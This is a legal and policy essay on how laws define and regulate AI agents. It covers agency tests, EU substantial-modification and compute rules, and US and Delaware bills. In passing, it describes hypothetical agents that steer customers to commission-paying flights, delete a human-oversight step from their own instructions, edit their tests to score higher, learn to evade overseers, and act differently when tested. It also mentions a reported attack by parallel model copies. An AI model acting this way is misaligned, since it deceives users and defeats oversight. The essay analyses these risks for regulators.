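If a road closes, the planner, given the updated map, finds another route, while the table still returns the old one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A thermostat does not meet this definition, because if an electrician wired its switch to a cooler, it would respond to a cold room by making it colder. The assistant agent would probably meet it, since it would stop using a "confirm"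 button once its instructions warned that the button cancels bookings.

This test is ambiguous when applied to the controller. Its parameters are fixed, so if extra bandwidth suddenly stopped helping a region, it might keep allocating bandwidth there. But if the engineers had trained it under those conditions, it would have learned a different policy. The controller therefore passes if "the system" includes its training and may fail otherwise. The same ambiguity applies to the thermostat, because its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. A statute that adopted the test would have to specify which changes count, and counting everything the designers might have done would classify most appliances as agents.

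MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), replaced the yes-or-no question with a score: how much better can an observer predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal? For one choice at a time, the score is

$$G_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log_2\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(s,a')}}$$

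The system's actual behaviour is $\pi$, and $U(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves the goal in situation $s$. The prediction $\pi_\beta$ favours actions that serve the goal, more strongly as $\beta$ rises. The observer picks the $\beta$ that best fits the behaviour and compares that fit with the fit of a blind guess among the $n$ options.

For example, suppose the assistant agent chooses among four flights on each of 100 trips and takes the cheapest on 70. The best prediction from the goal "buy the cheapest" gives that flight a 70% chance and each of the others 10%. The score is $0.7\log_2(0.7/0.25)+0.3\log_2(0.1/0.25)\approx0.64$ bits, out of a possible 2. Now suppose one of the four flights always belongs to an airline that pays the travel company a commission, and the agent takes this flight on 90 trips. The same calculation for the goal "earn the commission" gives about 1.37 bits.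 Commission predicts the agent's choices better than price does, even if the company told it only to save customers money.

This is useful evidence for an investigator, but it is not sufficient as a legal test. Someone has to think of the commission as a possible goal before they can measure whether the agent pursues it. If any goal is allowed, the measure becomes meaningless, because the refund script gets the maximum score for the goal "do exactly what this script does". A thermostat also gets the maximum score for keeping a room at 20 degrees, although with two actions that maximum is only 1 bit. A regulator would therefore have to set a list of plausible goals and a minimum score. The result also holds only for the situations observed, so an agent that behaves differently when tested can get a misleading score.

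Partly because of that last problem, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency inside the model. It divides agency into rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence towards a goal. For each property, a probe, which is a simple classifier, would be trained to detect it from the model's internal activity. A developer could then strengthen or weaken the property by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to that activity, $h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$. Regulators could set limits for each industry and an absolute ceiling, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

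Boddy and Joseph present this as a proposal that still needs testing. Even if the probes work, they would miss part of what makes a program an agent, because they don't measure the code around the model. That code can make an agent persist by restarting the model after every failure. The travel company could use the probes only if the firm that trained the model gave it access to the model's internal activity.

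### Where the two definitions disagree

The fifth limb of section 238(g) and the definition of a long-term planning agent clearly give the same result for only two of the six test systems.

| Test system | "Designed to act rationally" | Long-term planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No; it compares no options | No; it makes no plans |
| Planner | Probably | No; its plans cover hours |
| Controller | Yes | Depends on the horizon set in training |
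| Assistant agent | Yes | Probably not; the task ends with the trip |
| Self-editing agent | Yes | Yes, if its tests reward long-term gains |
| Agent team | Yes for each agent, doubtful for the team | Doubtful; depends on its standing instructions |

Most of the disagreement is about time. Neither the interview nor the passages that Osogami quotes specify how long "long" is, but an engineer could calculate a horizon for the controller. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that the engineer chooses. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a $\gamma$ of 0.999 gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps. If the controller reallocates bandwidth every second, that is less than 17 minutes, which few people would call long-term. An auditor could find $\gamma$ in one line of the training code.

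Agents built on language models have no equivalent setting for a user's task. The assistant agent plans as far ahead as the request requires, which is a few days for a trip to Lisbon by Thursday. If a customer asked it to keep a family's travel costs as low as possible for the next ten years, and the company let it keep notes, the same model would be planning over a long horizon. It is debatable whether the company "designed" the agent to do so, since the company designed it to accept whatever goal the customer types.

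The agent team raises the same doubt about design for a different reason. Each provider designed its agent to choose effective actions for a single job, such as negotiating one price. The manufacturer might tell its own agent to reduce purchasing costs over five years, and the team could pursue that goal through hundreds of orders. The manufacturer's agent would be the only long-term planner, since the other three plan only for the current order. A rule applied to each agent separately would cover the manufacturer's agent, but the assessment of its capability would probably leave out the help it gets from the other three.

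Of the six agents, the self-editing agent is the closest to what Cohen and his co-authors want to prevent. Their ban applies to development, so it would cover this agent even though the company never sells it. However, the agent sets up the training runs for its own successors, and if regulators counted each run's computation separately, every successor could stay below the computation threshold while building on the work of all the earlier ones.

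## Systems that change themselves after release

The EU's AI Act covers both the assistant agent and the self-editing agent, because Article 3(1) provides only that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as a self-learning capacity that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input can later produce a different result. The European Commission calls this capacity "facultative", or optional, so the Act doesn't require anyone to decide whether an agent that rewrites a file of instructions is really learning. That question could matter in Vietnam, where the law appears to require self-adaptation.

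It is harder to decide whether a changed system is still the one its provider assessed. This matters mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Before releasing one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. None of the six test systems is clearly high-risk, so suppose a software company sells a recruiting agent that ranks job applicants. The agent keeps notes on recruiters' corrections and can edit its own instructions. After six months of edits, it may rank people quite differently from the version that passed the assessment.

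### When a change makes a new system

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new AI system that needs a new conformity assessment. Changing the operating system or software architecture is its example of a change that may affect compliance.

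CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the concept comes from EU product-safety law. CERRE is a think tank, and its members Apple and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series. Under the Commission's guide to product-safety law, known as the Blue Guide, the provider need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect, so the new assessment is less of a burden than it sounds.

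CERRE uses a retailer's recruitment software to illustrate the difficulty. The retailer might regularly retrain it on recent applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist with a control the vendor supplied. The vendor might switch the software to a newer language model. Any of these changes could alter the system's risks, even though lowering the cut-off changes neither the code nor the training data. Whether they are substantial modifications depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider can avoid later assessments by making the first one broad.

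Article 43(4) applies this idea to systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not a substantial modification. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The recruiting agent could therefore learn from recruiters' corrections if its provider had worked out how much this might change the rankings and had tested the consequences.

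An agent can also change substantially through many small edits. Suppose the recruiting agent makes 100 edits, and each reduces the share of applicants over 55 whom it shortlists by 0.1 percentage points. An authority that compares each version with the one before may find no substantial modification, although the share has fallen by ten percentage points. It would do better to compare each version with the one the provider assessed, because Article 3(23) defines substantial modification by reference to the initial conformity assessment.

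### Who made the change

A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25(1)(b) and takes on a provider's duties. Under Article 25(1)(c), the same happens to a company that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system, builds a tool on it that ranks CVs, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering the model.

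These rules assume that a person or organisation made the change. When the recruiting agent rewrites its own ranking instructions, it cannot be the new provider, because the Act defines a provider only as a person or a body such as a company or public authority. The change can still be a substantial modification, since Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" and does not require that a person made it.

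The vendor is the natural choice because it is already the provider, it gave the agent permission to edit itself, and it can withdraw that permission in an update. The case against the employer is stronger if it switched on self-editing against the vendor's instructions or connected the agent to tools the vendor never tested.

Analogies from neighbouring rules point to different companies. For general-purpose models, the European Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor in deciding who made a modification. This suggests asking who controls the files that the agent can edit, which will often be the vendor. Under data protection law, responsibility falls instead on the user. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority holds the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes responsible for the personal data the agent processes,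 however autonomously it acts.

A change of purpose is harder to attribute, because an agent can change what it does but not what its provider intends. Suppose an employer gives a general-purpose agent access to its personnel systems, and a manager asks it to get a vacancy filled by Friday. The agent decides to rank the applicants, which is a high-risk use, though nobody deployed it for that. CERRE concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

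An authority could reply that the manager put the agent to that use by giving it an open-ended task and letting it read the applications. That seems fair in this case, but CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. An employer could become subject to the full set of high-risk duties because staff asked a chatbot to summarise CVs.

### Drift that nobody can trace

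In an April 2026 guide for companies, Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change in use. An agent may choose among documented tools or take account of what a user said earlier in the session, which is normal operation if the provider foresaw and tested it. An agent may also keep training on data from its users, which may count as a substantial modification unless the assessment covered it. The hardest case is behavioural drift, in which an agent finds new uses for its tools, accumulates memories that gradually alter how it works, or learns to evade its overseers.

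Some argue that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully be sold in the EU if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. The provider has to show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, but its evidence covers only the behaviour it assessed. If the provider cannot tell when the agent has gone beyond that behaviour, it cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements or whether a substantial modification has taken place.

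Ordinary variation can look like drift. Suppose the recruiting agent shortlisted 20% of applicants over 55 during its assessment. In a later month, 200 such people apply and it shortlists 30 of them, or 15%. An unchanged agent would produce a result that low by chance about one month in twenty. If 2,000 people had applied and the agent had shortlisted the same 15%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the applicants might have been less qualified that month.

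A saved copy of the assessed version would let the provider run the same applications through both versions and compare the results. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies. They also want continuous comparison of the agent's behaviour with the assessed behaviour, automatic alarms when the two differ too much, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. A provider that rents its language model from another firm may be unable to make this comparison once that firm retires the old model.

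The argument is sound except that it overstates the current law. Nannini and colleagues call their conclusion "the current legal position" because, they say, the requirements already bind. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, those rules do not prevent a company from selling a recruiting agent with untraceable drift.

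A provider could also reply that the argument requires too much certainty. Every product based on machine learning encounters situations that its maker never tested, and Article 43(4) expressly allows some systems to go on learning. This reply is good if the agent's behavior has changed only slightly, but it fails if the agent has learned to avoid oversight, because the system no longer meets one of the requirements and the provider doesn't know it.

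CERRE takes a more accommodating approach, proposing that the Commission publish criteria and lists of examples. A change would probably count as a substantial modification under these criteria if it created new risks or significantly affected performance, bias or robustness. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Clear criteria would help a provider only once it has noticed a change.

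Nannini and colleagues see a deeper mismatch between drift and the Blue Guide, which was written for separate software updates. The Guide's test depends on whether an update altered the product's functions in an unanticipated way, whether the risk has changed or increased, and whether someone has made the modified product available. Drift is gradual, and the same copy of an agent can drift without anyone distributing it again. Article 3(23) does not require redistribution, only a change after release. But it still refers to "a change", and when an agent drifts, there may be no particular day on which the change happened.

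### One third of the original computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies another firm's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The proposed indicator of a significant change is that the company used more than a third as much computation for the modification as went into training the original model. The guidelines are not binding.

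Suppose that the self-editing agent runs on a model that its company obtained from another firm, which trained it with $10^{25}$ operations. The agent retrains the model 1,000 times, using $10^{21}$ operations each time. The threshold is

$$\tfrac13\times10^{25}\approx3.33\times10^{24}.$$

Each round uses 0.01% of the original computation, so a thousand rounds use $10^{24}$ operations, or 10%. After 1,000 rounds, the company is still below a third, whether the rounds are counted separately or together.

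If the agent keeps retraining itself, it matters whether the rounds are counted together or separately. No single round crosses the threshold, but the combined total does at round 3,334, which an agent that retrains itself every hour would reach in less than five months. The total crosses sooner if the original training used less computation. If the first firm had used $10^{24}$ operations, the agent would pass a third of that at round 334, and after 1,000 rounds it would have used as much computation as the original training.

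The guidelines do not specify whether to add up the computation from separate rounds of training. Adding it up is the better reading, although the guidelines refer to the computation used for "the modification", in the singular, which supports counting each round separately. The European Commission chose the threshold because it expects that much computation to change a model significantly, and many short rounds can change a model as much as one long one. Training is also a long series of small updates, so a company can decide where one round ends and the next begins.

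The total also depends on which operations count. For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, the Commission generally counts all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, but it leaves out exploratory research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". The self-editing agent learns the lessons itself, so the exclusion's wording does not cover trial runs whose results the agent uses to design a round. If it makes nine such runs of $10^{21}$ operations for every round it keeps, each round would count as $10^{22}$ operations, and the agent would pass a third of $10^{25}$ at round 334 instead of round 3,334.

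A different rule applies if the company trained the original model itself. The Commission treats any later changes a provider makes to its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so no amount of retraining creates a new model. However, the provider has to track the cumulative training compute. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, so formally the first round of retraining takes this model over the threshold, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. In practice, the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and a single round of $10^{21}$ operations is far smaller than that margin.

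A company that modifies another firm's model and crosses the one-third threshold often takes on fairly light duties, mostly to document the modification and the new training data. The duties are heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the company must then assess and reduce that risk in the modified model. They also apply only if the model reaches the market, and a model used only for internal research may never reach it.

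Computation is a rough measure of how much a model has changed. A short round of training that teaches a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might use far less than a third of the original computation. The guidelines leave some room for such cases by calling the threshold "indicative". The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less, because it describes companies as becoming providers only when they exceed a third. A company whose agent had made a small but dangerous change would probably cite the FAQ to argue that it had not become a provider.

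### Memory, instructions, code and parameters

An agent can change its memory, instructions, code or parameters, and the two EU rules differ in which of these they cover.

| What changes | Substantial modification of a high-risk system | One-third guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Possible, but easy to miss | Not counted |
| Instructions | Possible, even from one added line | Not counted |
| Code | Possible; new software architecture is an example in the Act | Not counted |
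| Parameters | Possible, unless the provider planned the change | Counted |

The rule on substantial modification can cover all four because it depends on the effect of a change. If the recruiting agent adds "do not ask a recruiter to confirm rejections" to its instructions, it removes a form of human oversight that the provider presumably relied on in its assessment. The one-third guideline would not cover this edit because it involves no training. It also would not cover an agent that became more capable by writing itself better tools.

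Changes to an agent's memory are the easiest to overlook, because no one releases a new version when an agent saves a note. A note that is harmless by itself can affect later decisions in combination with others. After a year, two employers' copies of the same agent may behave differently, so the provider would have to test the agent with the memories it has built up at each customer.

It is unclear whether an agent that rewrites its own code counts as a system that continues to learn under Article 43(4). Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include an agent that rewrites the loop that runs it. But the same recital lists a new software architecture among the changes that may require another assessment. Article 3(23) makes this conflict less important because its definition of substantial modification excludes any change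 that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learned it. The provider's documentation before release therefore matters more than whether the agent edited code or parameters.

### Change plans for medical devices

American regulators faced this problem earlier with medical software. A manufacturer normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process suits a device that changes every few years, but it is slow for software that improves whenever its maker retrains it. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

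In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could allow a release only if the retrained program found at least as many strokes as the old version in a fixed set of test scans. If it found fewer, the maker would have to keep the old version or go back to the FDA.

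Article 43(4) works similarly, but with less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews the American plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own conformity, so the company that benefits from a broad plan also decides whether the plan is acceptable. An authority may disagree later, but by then the agent may have been changing itself for months.

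Change plans suit the stroke program better than the self-editing agent because the program's maker can describe the retraining in advance, but nobody can list the agent's edits in advance. A provider could instead specify which files the agent may edit and which tests every new version must pass. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy Article 43(4), which requires the provider to determine the changes, not just the limits on them. The agent would also have to be unable to edit the tests, since an agent that keeps whatever raises its score might otherwise change them to score higher.

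A change plan for one system also leaves out its effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and an alarm system uses that estimate to decide how readily to alert the ward. The first vendor retrains its system under a change plan, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The estimates now mean something slightly different from those used to test the alarm system, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

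The agent team could fail in the same way. If the negotiating agent's provider follows its plan and updates the agent to reach agreements faster, the payment agent may start receiving contracts unlike any it was tested on. If the rule applies to each agent separately, neither provider has to assess anything again, because the negotiating agent's update was planned and the payment agent has not changed.

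## Laws that single out large models or name AI agents

Rules on substantial modification apply to one AI system at a time. Other laws regulate large models, a component that many agents share, and a few recent texts define the agent itself.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

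Of the assistant agent, the controller and the planner, only the assistant agent runs on such a model.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk above $10^{25}$ operations, but the Commission can designate a model below that figure using the factors in Annex XIII. Most of these factors concern size and reach, such as the number of parameters and the number of business users in the EU. The Act comes closest to a rule about agents in two other factors the annex lists, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to".

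The reference to tools is awkward because a model has no tools until somebody connects them. The same model might have none in a translation product and fifty in a purchasing agent. The phrase makes most sense if it means tools that the model's provider supplies or trained the model to use. The payment service that the travel company connected would then not count, even though the assistant agent needs it to spend money.

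### Where a model ends

Sun and colleagues find that official texts define systems more often than models. Across academic papers and policy documents, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. The academic share is small, since only 37 of the 896 papers they screened met their criteria. Some definitions treat a model as the product of training, while others treat it as a representation of something in the world, which suits a weather model better than a language model.

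Sun and colleagues propose that a neural network model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses those parameters. Everything else belongs to the system. The self-editing agent therefore changes the system when it rewrites its instructions, memory or code, and changes the model only when it retrains the parameters.

This boundary can decide who is punished. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had built around the model had caused it to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The disclosures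 did not alter the model, which may still have contained the data.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, also makes it unclear where a model ends and an agent begins. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer how to generate outputs, which is how other California statutes define AI in general. A lawyer could therefore argue that the whole assistant agent is a "model" under SB 53. That reading would change little, because the law's duties depend on how much computation went into training, and the code that runs the agent's loop adds none.

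### Computation thresholds

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above 500 million dollars, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same computation threshold, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. The governor signed that act in December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the replacement identifies large developers by revenue instead of computation.

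| Rule | Training computation | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | $10^{23}$, as a guide | Documentation and a copyright policy | August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | $10^{25}$, as a presumption | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | August 2025 |
| California, frontier model | $10^{26}$ | Safety framework, for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York, frontier model | $10^{26}$ | Safety protocols, for large developers | January 2027 |

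Engineers can estimate the computation before training begins. For a typical language model it is roughly

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $6\times10^{11}\times1.5\times10^{13}=9\times10^{24}$ operations. That is slightly below the EU's presumption of systemic risk and less than a tenth of the American threshold.

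A security company might build an agent on this model, add a network scanner and a place to run code, and let the agent attempt each break-in a thousand times. None of this counts towards the threshold, because none of it is training. Osogami's objection that training computation can understate an agent's abilities therefore applies here too.

Several models working together can also do things that none could do alone. If five agents each run on a different model trained with $4\times10^{25}$ operations, the models' combined training took $2\times10^{26}$ operations. The state laws do not cover any of these models, because they count each model's training separately.

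*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges part of this in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose "significant catastrophic risk" and may then need new legislation. The finding covers weaker models but does not mention what developers can build around them.

A threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which companies must plan for catastrophes. A developer knows the figure in advance, an inspector can check it against computing records, and small companies can easily tell that the law does not apply to them. But a threshold is a poor way to identify agents. It excludes the script and the planner for good reason, but it treats the assistant agent the same whether the agent only suggests flights or also pays for them. Even if the agent's model exceeds the threshold, the duties fall on the firm that trained the model, and they concern catastrophes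 rather than wrong bookings.

### Models that never leave the company

Some of SB 53's duties apply before a model is released. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. ZwillGen counts this reporting among the law's main requirements. A developer doesn't have to publish its report about a new model until outsiders get access to the model.

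These provisions could cover the self-editing agent even though no customer ever uses it, but only if its company has enough revenue and a model above the threshold. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so separate rounds are added together, whereas the EU's one-third guideline leaves open whether to add them. But if the agent starts from a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations and uses $10^{21}$ in each round, it would need 90,000 rounds to reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$, or more than ten years at one round an hour.

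The attack on Hugging Face shows why internal use matters. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agents were parallel copies of advanced models that OpenAI was still testing, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A law about models suits this case well because one developer controlled the models behind all the agents. Coverage is less clear in the EU, where the law excludes research before release.

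### The agent team as a unit

The agent team is a harder case because its four agents come from the manufacturer and three other providers. All four might run on one rented model. Under the EU's Act, that model's provider would have to give documentation of what the model can do and where it fails to each company that builds on it. The provider could also test how copies of the model behave when they negotiate with each other. If the agents run on four different models, no model provider has much reason to test the combination.

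Article 3(63) cannot cover the team, since a group of products is not a model. The team would have to be a single AI system under Article 3(1), and the Act does not specify how to count systems. One approach is to count everything that works on a given task as one system. Each order for parts would then create a system that exists for a few minutes, and the next order would create a different one if the manufacturer's agent picked other partners. Nobody could write technical documentation for such a system before using it.

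Treating the manufacturer's agent and all the agents it has permission to call as one system would be more practical. The manufacturer sets that permission in advance, can keep a record of it and can withdraw it. The Act's definition of a provider could allow this reading, because it includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. But connecting four finished products hardly seems like "developing" a system, and if it did count, any office that linked two AI tools might become a provider.

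Article 25(4) partly solves this for high-risk systems. It requires the provider to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, tool or component that it builds in, setting out the information and help the supplier will give. If the team recruited staff instead of buying parts, and the manufacturer counted as its provider, the other three companies would owe the manufacturer that help. This works if a person selects the suppliers, but works badly if the agents find each other anew for every job, unless the agents can also make the agreements themselves. American law has long allowed programs to make contracts.

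### The "electronic agent" of 1999

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that 49 American states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances". At least part of this must happen "without review or action by an individual". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost the same definition.

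The refund script qualifies because it responds to an electronic claim by paying money, and nobody reviews the payment. The assistant agent also qualifies, even if the customer approves each purchase, because it searches and fills in forms without review and the definition covers independent action "in whole or in part". The planner probably meets the wording because it responds to a dispatcher's entry, but the act concerns dealings between parties and has nothing to regulate when a company plans its own routes.

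The definition requires neither inference nor a goal. It can be this broad because nobody has to register an electronic agent or assess its risks, and because the rule in section 14 is as useful for a script as for a language model. Under that rule, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing.

The drafters also foresaw systems like the self-editing agent. In their official comment, they assume that programs stay within preset instructions, but expect that some may one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and even modify their own instructions. They invite courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

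The act lets a person undo certain slips made while dealing with a program that gave no chance to correct them, but it has no matching rule for the program's own errors. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting addresses such errors by barring a seller from relying on an action by the buyer's system that the buyer could not reasonably have expected, if the seller should have realised this. China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 binds whoever uses an "automatic information system" to make a contract, but does not define the term.

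### Senator Warner's "custodial user agent"

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give consumers' agents a right to use large online platforms. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as one of the first serious federal attempts to regulate such agents.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office published in June 2026, defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent "expressly authorized by a user to interact with a large online platform provider". The agent must act on that user's behalf in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year.

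The draft also adopts the federal definition of artificial intelligence, but its definition of the agent does not use the term. A ten-line script that reorders printer ink from a large online shop every month would therefore seem to qualify, if its owner has authorised it properly. The refund script does not qualify, because it works for the shop and no customer has authorised it. The planner does not qualify either, because it deals with no platform. The assistant agent qualifies when it books through a large platform.

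Because the definition includes features of a well-behaved agent, it excludes any agent whose authority is undocumented or that the user cannot easily dismiss. Such an agent also escapes the duties attached to the definition. Its provider would lose the right of access to platforms, which may be a sufficient penalty if the agent has no other way to reach them. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and use a platform as if they were the user. The least transparent agents could therefore keep their access and avoid the duties.

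For agents that qualify, the June draft sets duties like those of a trustee, and no contract can waive them. The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, keep records in real time, and not use personal data for advertising. It also must not act in a way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, that wording does not cover an assistant that favours an airline paying commission to the travel company, because the money benefits the company and not the software. The duty to meet the user's reasonable expectations would probably cover this case.

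The draft would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and it counts a person who runs an agent for personal use as a provider. So a hobbyist with a home-made shopping program would have to register before using a platform's interface for agents.

The draft's rule on delegation is the most useful part for teams of agents. An agent may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the second agent then has the same duties as the first. Because the duties apply to each agent that receives authority, there is no need to decide whether a team is one system or several. If the agent team bought parts on a large platform, its search agent could not hand the payment to an outside agent just because the manufacturer had allowed delegation in general.

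The bill does not specify how losses from an agent's mistakes are divided among the user, seller, platform and provider. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than expected. The bill also does not determine when an agent can legally bind its user.

### Delaware's companies run by agents

Delaware has already enacted the General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), which directed the state's AI commission to design a "regulatory sandbox" (a supervised trial with some rules suspended) for technologies that use "agentic artificial intelligence". The resulting draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new business type, the "artificial intelligence company", managed by an AI agent and owned by one person or business.

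The draft defines an AI agent as a software system that perceives its environment, decides autonomously, and "takes actions to implement specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". Its separate definition of AI copies the federal wording on human-defined objectives, but a system can be an "AI agent" without meeting that definition.

The refund script fits this definition surprisingly well. It reads claims, decides them, pays money and works unsupervised towards a goal that the shop fixed in advance. The only real doubt is whether following two conditions amounts to making "autonomous decisions". The planner fits less well, because a dispatcher starts each search and the drivers act on the result. The assistant agent meets most of the definition, but its goals are "predetermined" only in the sense that a customer types each one before it starts. An agent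 that runs a whole business has the same problem to a greater degree, because running a shop profitably, for example, is hardly a specific goal. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent decides on stock and prices and hires staff.

Under the EU's Act, a company gains by arguing that its software is not AI, but Delaware's draft would give it a reason to argue that its software is an AI agent. The owner would generally not be liable for the company's debts and could ask for exemptions from other rules. A loose definition could therefore let an ordinary script serve as a manager. The draft relies on other controls to prevent this. A committee must approve each applicant, the company must hold a minimum amount of capital, and the test must be novel and end within 24 months.

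The draft handles an agent's state of mind more cleverly than its goals. It presumes that the agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen, so nobody would need an investigation like METR's to establish what the agent was really trying to do. The presumption about knowledge is much broader. It covers any fact the agent "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. For an agent built on a language model, that might include a supplier's fraud mentioned in an old news report in the training data.

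According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October requesting documents and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI projects. Law professor Andrew Baker considers the protection for owners too generous. Owners would lose it for fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or allowing activities they knew or should have known were outside the company's stated purpose.

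### Whether agents need a category of their own

Supporters of a separate category want to give agents rights or a legal identity, which existing definitions of AI cannot do. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that truly independent agents could counter the power of platforms by finding better deals and avoiding manipulative designs. Platforms have reason to keep such agents out, so the agents need a right of access. A law must specify who holds that right, because granting it to every "AI system" would include spam filters.

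*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) starts from a different worry, that AI agents may already be able to operate companies. Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents this. If agents can already do so, a special form of company would at least give people they harm somebody to sue. Both writers have an interest in the plan, since Nay runs an AI company and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, whose office would administer the trial.

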